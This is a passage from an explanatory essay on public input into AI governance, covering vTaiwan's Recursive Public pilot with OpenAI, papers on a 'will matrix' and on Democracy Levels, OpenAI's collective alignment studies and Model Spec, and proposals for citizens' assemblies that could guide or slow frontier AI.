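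The pilot was also not tied to any decision. vTaiwan's meetings normally include someone who responds for the authorities. The organisers invited OpenAI to the September meeting, but no representative came, although the hosts said the company had joined a round table in Britain. They raised the risk of "open washing", in which a company uses public consultation to improve its image, and hoped to reduce it by publishing their materials and involving OpenAI in later discussions. One participant objected that advising a private company was different from advising a government, because a company had no right to judge what counts as bias. A host replied that vTaiwan was acting as an independent community trying to influence OpenAI, not as its consultant.

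vTaiwan's members returned to this imbalance afterwards. For the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, Jia-Wei Cui, a co-author of the pilot report, wrote that participants saw a rare chance to influence AI developers but doubted that the developers would take them seriously. Undated meeting notes from g0v, the civic technology community from which vTaiwan grew, record vTaiwan's view that companies lacked incentives and that power was unequal. The draft outline in vTaiwan's *20240222 TiCTeC call for proposal* (2024) is blunter: "It's down to OpenAI in the end to decide how their AI would work." These were working notes for a conference talk, which Shu Yang Lin, another co-author, was due to give that June, according to mySociety (2024).

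Cui also described difficulties that more power would not solve. Many participants knew little about AI, but consulting experts first could discourage everyone else. The issues were also hard to separate. At the September meeting, one participant complained that the organisers had put copyright under privacy. Others complained that the organisers had not distinguished between the data a model learns from and the answers it may give.

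Devine and colleagues proposed a follow-up focused on "a single concrete decision made by industry". It would bring together a few groups, including young people, experts, company staff and people from particular regions, and give them limited decision-making power. The team also recommended machine translation, so that people could deliberate in their own languages, and more information about participants' backgrounds to help interpret the clusters. It asked OpenAI to stay in contact with the participants, since they now had experience of the process.

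## How much power public input should have

Participants in the Recursive Public could not know what, if anything, OpenAI would do with their votes. Devine co-wrote two papers relevant to this problem. One is about when a vote expresses what a person wants to happen, and the other gives a scale for how much decision-making power an organisation has handed over. Neither paper identifies which passages Devine wrote, so the arguments can only be attributed to the co-authors as a group.

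### The "will of humanity"

Konya and colleagues start from the belief that humanity should choose its own future, and they say their paper is probably not for anyone who would rather leave that choice to a superior artificial intelligence. They want powerful systems, including governments, companies and eventually AI, to pursue the "will of humanity". Following Thomas Hobbes, they define a person's will as the final preference, after deliberation, that leads them to act. The will of humanity is the set of everyone's final preferences about all possible futures.

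They propose representing it with a "will matrix", a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future. Each cell records how well the statement fits the person's will. The matrix is laid out like Polis's grid of votes but would in principle cover everyone alive.

Nobody could complete a grid of every person's judgment of every statement. Konya and colleagues imagine that everyone in the world adds one statement and then judges statements non-stop for a year, at ten seconds each. They would complete about 0.04 percent of the grid. Someone therefore has to choose which statements people see. For a legislature that passes a few lasting laws, Konya and colleagues suggest stable views that many people share. For an AI system that takes millions of different actions, they would include points of disagreement, because these help to show which actions to avoid.

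On their account, an action reveals a person's will only if it is deliberate and voluntary and has an effect on the future that everyone involved understands, so an ordinary survey would not be enough. An appendix works through the simplest case, an AI system with two possible actions and a matrix with two statements. Each action fits only one of the statements. The system adds up the numbers in each column and takes the action with the higher total.

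Suppose, to give the case some content, that the system can either answer a medical question itself or refer the user to a doctor.

| | Statement 1: AI should answer medical questions itself | Statement 2: AI should refer medical questions to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Ana has not voted yet. If she agrees with Statement 1, her 0 becomes 1, the totals become 2 and 1, and the system answers the question. If she disagrees, her 0 becomes −1, the totals become 0 and 1, and the system refers the user to a doctor. With thousands of voters, her vote would rarely settle the outcome. But she does not know how the others will vote, so agreeing still raises the chance that the system answers.

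In the general version, agreeing adds *c* to her entry and disagreeing subtracts *c*. The gap between the totals moves by *c* in the direction she expected if *c* is positive and at least one system acts on the totals. The proof also covers pairwise votes like those in CIP's 2023 survey. Choosing one statement over another adds *b* to the first entry and subtracts *b* from the second, so the gap moves by 2*b*. If no system uses the matrix, the vote has no such effect, however carefully the voter considered it.

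The proof is short because it leaves out the difficult parts. It assumes that the system correctly predicts the results of its actions. Adding up the columns also gives every vote the same weight, so a large, nearly indifferent majority beats a minority that cares a great deal. Konya and colleagues chose this rule to keep the example simple, and they take no firm position on how to combine conflicting wills, though many real decisions would depend on it.

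Aviv Ovadya, one of the co-authors, supported the paper's overall direction but published his reservations in another appendix. He thought the phrase "the will of humanity" could wrongly suggest that humanity has a single coherent set of goals. He also thought that calling the result a "signal" might suggest that it is enough to guide decisions, even if it comes mainly from polls and lacks the context that deliberation provides. He feared that people who put the ideas into practice would lose sight of the underlying aims.

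The definition does allow for conflict, since it keeps each person's preferences separate. Ovadya's concern is stronger where the paper reduces those preferences to a single number. The co-authors estimate, for example, that about 5 of the 20 terawatts of power that humanity uses go to things that align with its will. To get this figure, they assume a share of 60 percent in liberal democracies and 10 percent in the most closed autocracies. These percentages are guesses, but giving the total in terawatts makes them look like measurements.

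### The Democracy Levels

The second paper, by Ovadya and colleagues, is about who makes each decision and does not rely on the idea of a common will. They begin with a "unilateral authority", such as a company that writes the rules for its own AI, and describe how it could hand power to a democratic process in steps. They took inspiration from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes from the driver to the software. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI may try to persuade people.

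| Level | Role of the democratic process | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Informs the decision, when the company asks and on a question it chooses | The public makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
| L2 | Specifies a full decision that takes effect by default | The public writes the rules, which the company can amend or veto only by a method or criteria set in advance |
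| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must apply the public's rules unless an established process finds them infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically and makes binding decisions | A set condition, such as the planned deployment of a model, triggers a new process |
| L5 | Governs the system itself | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes start |

If the company does nothing, the recommendations lapse at L1, but the public's rules take effect at L2. A company can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can limit a binding process to a fixed period, such as two years.

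A higher level is not always better, because a company could bind itself to a badly made decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess three groups of qualities alongside the level. Process quality covers whether participants are representative, informed and able to deliberate, whether their decisions are specific enough to carry out, and whether the process resists manipulation and can be checked by outsiders. Delegation covers whether the authority has built the process into its operations, has committed to the results and can legally and technically bind itself to them. Trust covers whether the public knows about the process, takes part and accepts it, and whether outside watchdogs can hold the authority to its promises.

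The level alone is a poor measure of how democratic a process is, as Meta's Oversight Board shows. The co-authors place its rulings on individual posts at L4 because they bind the company, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

They describe Anthropic's 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI as "arguably" L1. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed and evaluated principles for an AI model to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one clause to train a released model. The project could have counted as L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the principles. A binding commitment to adopt them could have raised it to L3.

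### Objections to sharing power

The co-authors think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when the decision affects third parties who cannot easily opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is the safety threshold a company must meet before it releases a more capable model.

This partly answers the libertarian objection that people should decide for themselves how to use AI. Ovadya and colleagues agree that individuals should make most decisions, but say that one user's choice cannot settle a question that affects everyone else. They add that people cannot switch freely between AI systems that companies have built into their devices and services. They also make an exception where people's behaviour differs from what they would want on reflection. That exception needs limits, because an assembly could use it to overrule almost any habit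 its members thought unwise.

Others would leave the matter to governments because companies have a poor record on the social problems they cause. The co-authors reply that companies are closer to the relevant information and can act faster than regulators, that governments may themselves be undemocratic, and that AI crosses borders. This is a good argument for what they propose, which is public processes inside companies as well as regulation. But these processes may lack a parliament's power to compel a company, because the company that created them may be able to close them. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how far a company can bind itself.

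A third group of critics holds that companies serve society best by maximising profit. Ovadya and colleagues respond that this works only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which generally requires government action. They also argue that sharing power can be better for a company than new regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. This second argument is weaker above L1, since a company may gain much of the goodwill by asking for the public's opinion while keeping the final say.

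Accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, fear that public processes would slow it down and help undemocratic rivals. The co-authors answer that democratic systems do not have to be slow, and that better decisions and regulation may even speed up innovation. Their reply depends largely on what future processes might achieve. In their questionnaire for choosing a level, emergencies and rapidly changing conditions are reasons to choose a lower one, although they think L4 processes could handle foreseeable urgent situations. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency to set the limits within which officials may then act quickly.

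### Applying both papers to the Recursive Public

Neither group of co-authors appears to have rated the Recursive Public, so applying their tests to it is a matter of interpretation. L1 fits best, because the results informed OpenAI and the company was free to ignore them. The fit is imperfect because the authority chooses the question at L1, while participants in the agenda-setting exercise could raise their own priorities and so set part of the agenda.

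The scale has no level at which the public can choose the subject but not the outcome. The public controls when and how processes start only at L4 and L5, where its decisions are already binding. Yet choosing the subject still gives people some power, since they may raise a problem that the company would rather avoid.

The framework also gives reasons against making the pilot's results binding. The participants were volunteers, and some of their most popular statements, such as the call to involve civil society in regulation, were too general for a company to carry out directly.

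The test in Konya and colleagues' appendix gives a less certain result. It requires a vote to make an outcome more likely, which an advisory vote can do. The co-authors cite the use of Polis on ride-hailing policy in Taiwan as an example of sensing people's will, although that consultation did not make the law. Votes in the Recursive Public may have influenced OpenAI in a similar way. But voters could not know how, so the effect was not "mutually understood", and by that standard the pilot recorded people's opinions rather than their will.

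### OpenAI's use of public input since the grants

OpenAI published its lessons from the ten grants in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024). It reported that many teams found public opinion changed often, even from day to day. This seems to support Devine's case for continuing deliberation, but some of the change may have been noise, in which case asking again would only record more noise. OpenAI concluded that a process should capture people's more lasting values and recur often enough to detect meaningful changes.

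Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which could skew the results. Another team ran into a problem with simple vote-counting that the will matrix doesn't solve. Each of its sessions included a few people who felt strongly that AI assistants should never refuse certain questions, and majority voting produced rules that they strongly opposed. OpenAI reported that the Recursive Public and one other project showed both interest in using AI to improve democracy and caution about how much power to give AI systems and their developers.

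The company then set up a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. Its other task was to pilot the grant teams' prototypes. In February 2025 OpenAI mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people had reviewed its models' behaviour and some proposed rules, and said it wanted to consider much broader input in future.

That August, OpenAI compared public views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and 20 prompts whose best answer is debatable, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time.

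This figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, a random ranking would have matched about half of people's choices. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training more than the Spec.

The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed amendments, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OpenAI accepted a change on political content for broad audiences. At that stage, it did not agree to allow political content tailored to particular people or groups, or erotica for adults.

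OpenAI had a reasonable argument for its caution about tailored political content. Participants had judged individual answers, and a person can find one tailored message harmless without considering the effect of millions. In a deliberation, they could have considered that risk themselves. Instead, OpenAI's staff weighed it for them and did not check the final proposals with them. The exercise led to a change in the Spec but remained at L1. L2 would have required the amendments to take effect by default and OpenAI to decide in advance how it could reject them.

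OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes further investment in collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". In October the company reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It is unclear whether public input shaped this version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the models. Users can steer their own conversations, but that does not give them a say in the rules for everyone.

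### Proposals for assemblies with more authority

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, advised OpenAI on the 2023 grant programme and thinks the company did far too little with it. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she urged OpenAI to finish what it had started and also criticised Anthropic. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, run with CIP and about 1,000 Americans, had produced a model that was less biased in some areas than one using the company's own principles. Yet the new constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 was written by a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

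Landemore proposes a global consultation in three stages. The first would use AI models to survey hundreds of millions of people about what they want from AI and to draft a statement within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft together online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would meet, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text. The plan resembles the chain of deliberations that Devine's team wanted, but on a much larger scale.

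The resulting "constitution" would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. Those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or computer chips. Other governments and companies would have to impose these penalties, so the document's force would depend on how many supported it. The first stage would also rely on the companies that the public is supposed to guide. Landemore concedes that their models tend to reduce the diversity of the world's moral views and that the people they reach may be unrepresentative. She expects the slower stages to correct these faults.

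In September she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) that a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments could slow the development of the most advanced systems. They compare the companies and countries in the AI race to hunters in a "stag hunt", a problem from game theory. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for the hare.

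Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each of two companies, racing is worth 1 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A company then does better by slowing down if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. It needs reassurance, and Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by the labs, using the labs' own risk thresholds, cannot provide enough of it. But the argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 4, a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. An assembly would then need some means of compelling the company to slow down.

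Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign active in 2026, is trying to bring community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

Public institutions may struggle to run such processes well. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and that the constraints are "political and bureaucratic". Governments lack staff with the technical knowledge to assess the tools. They write loose specifications, which vendors interpret to suit themselves, and they often waive their right to audit the software or exercise it poorly.

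Weinberg writes about public bodies such as parliaments and local governments, and the article relies more on argument than on measurement. Still, OpenAI's experience is consistent with it, since by 2025 the company had a working method for turning public preferences into draft rules but had not given the public power to adopt them. Weinberg recommends that public bodies have AI tools independently tested for whether their summaries preserve minority views, and that any tool that fails be barred. Like Devine's team, Weinberg also wants participants to check the summaries, and wants this done before decision-makers receive them.
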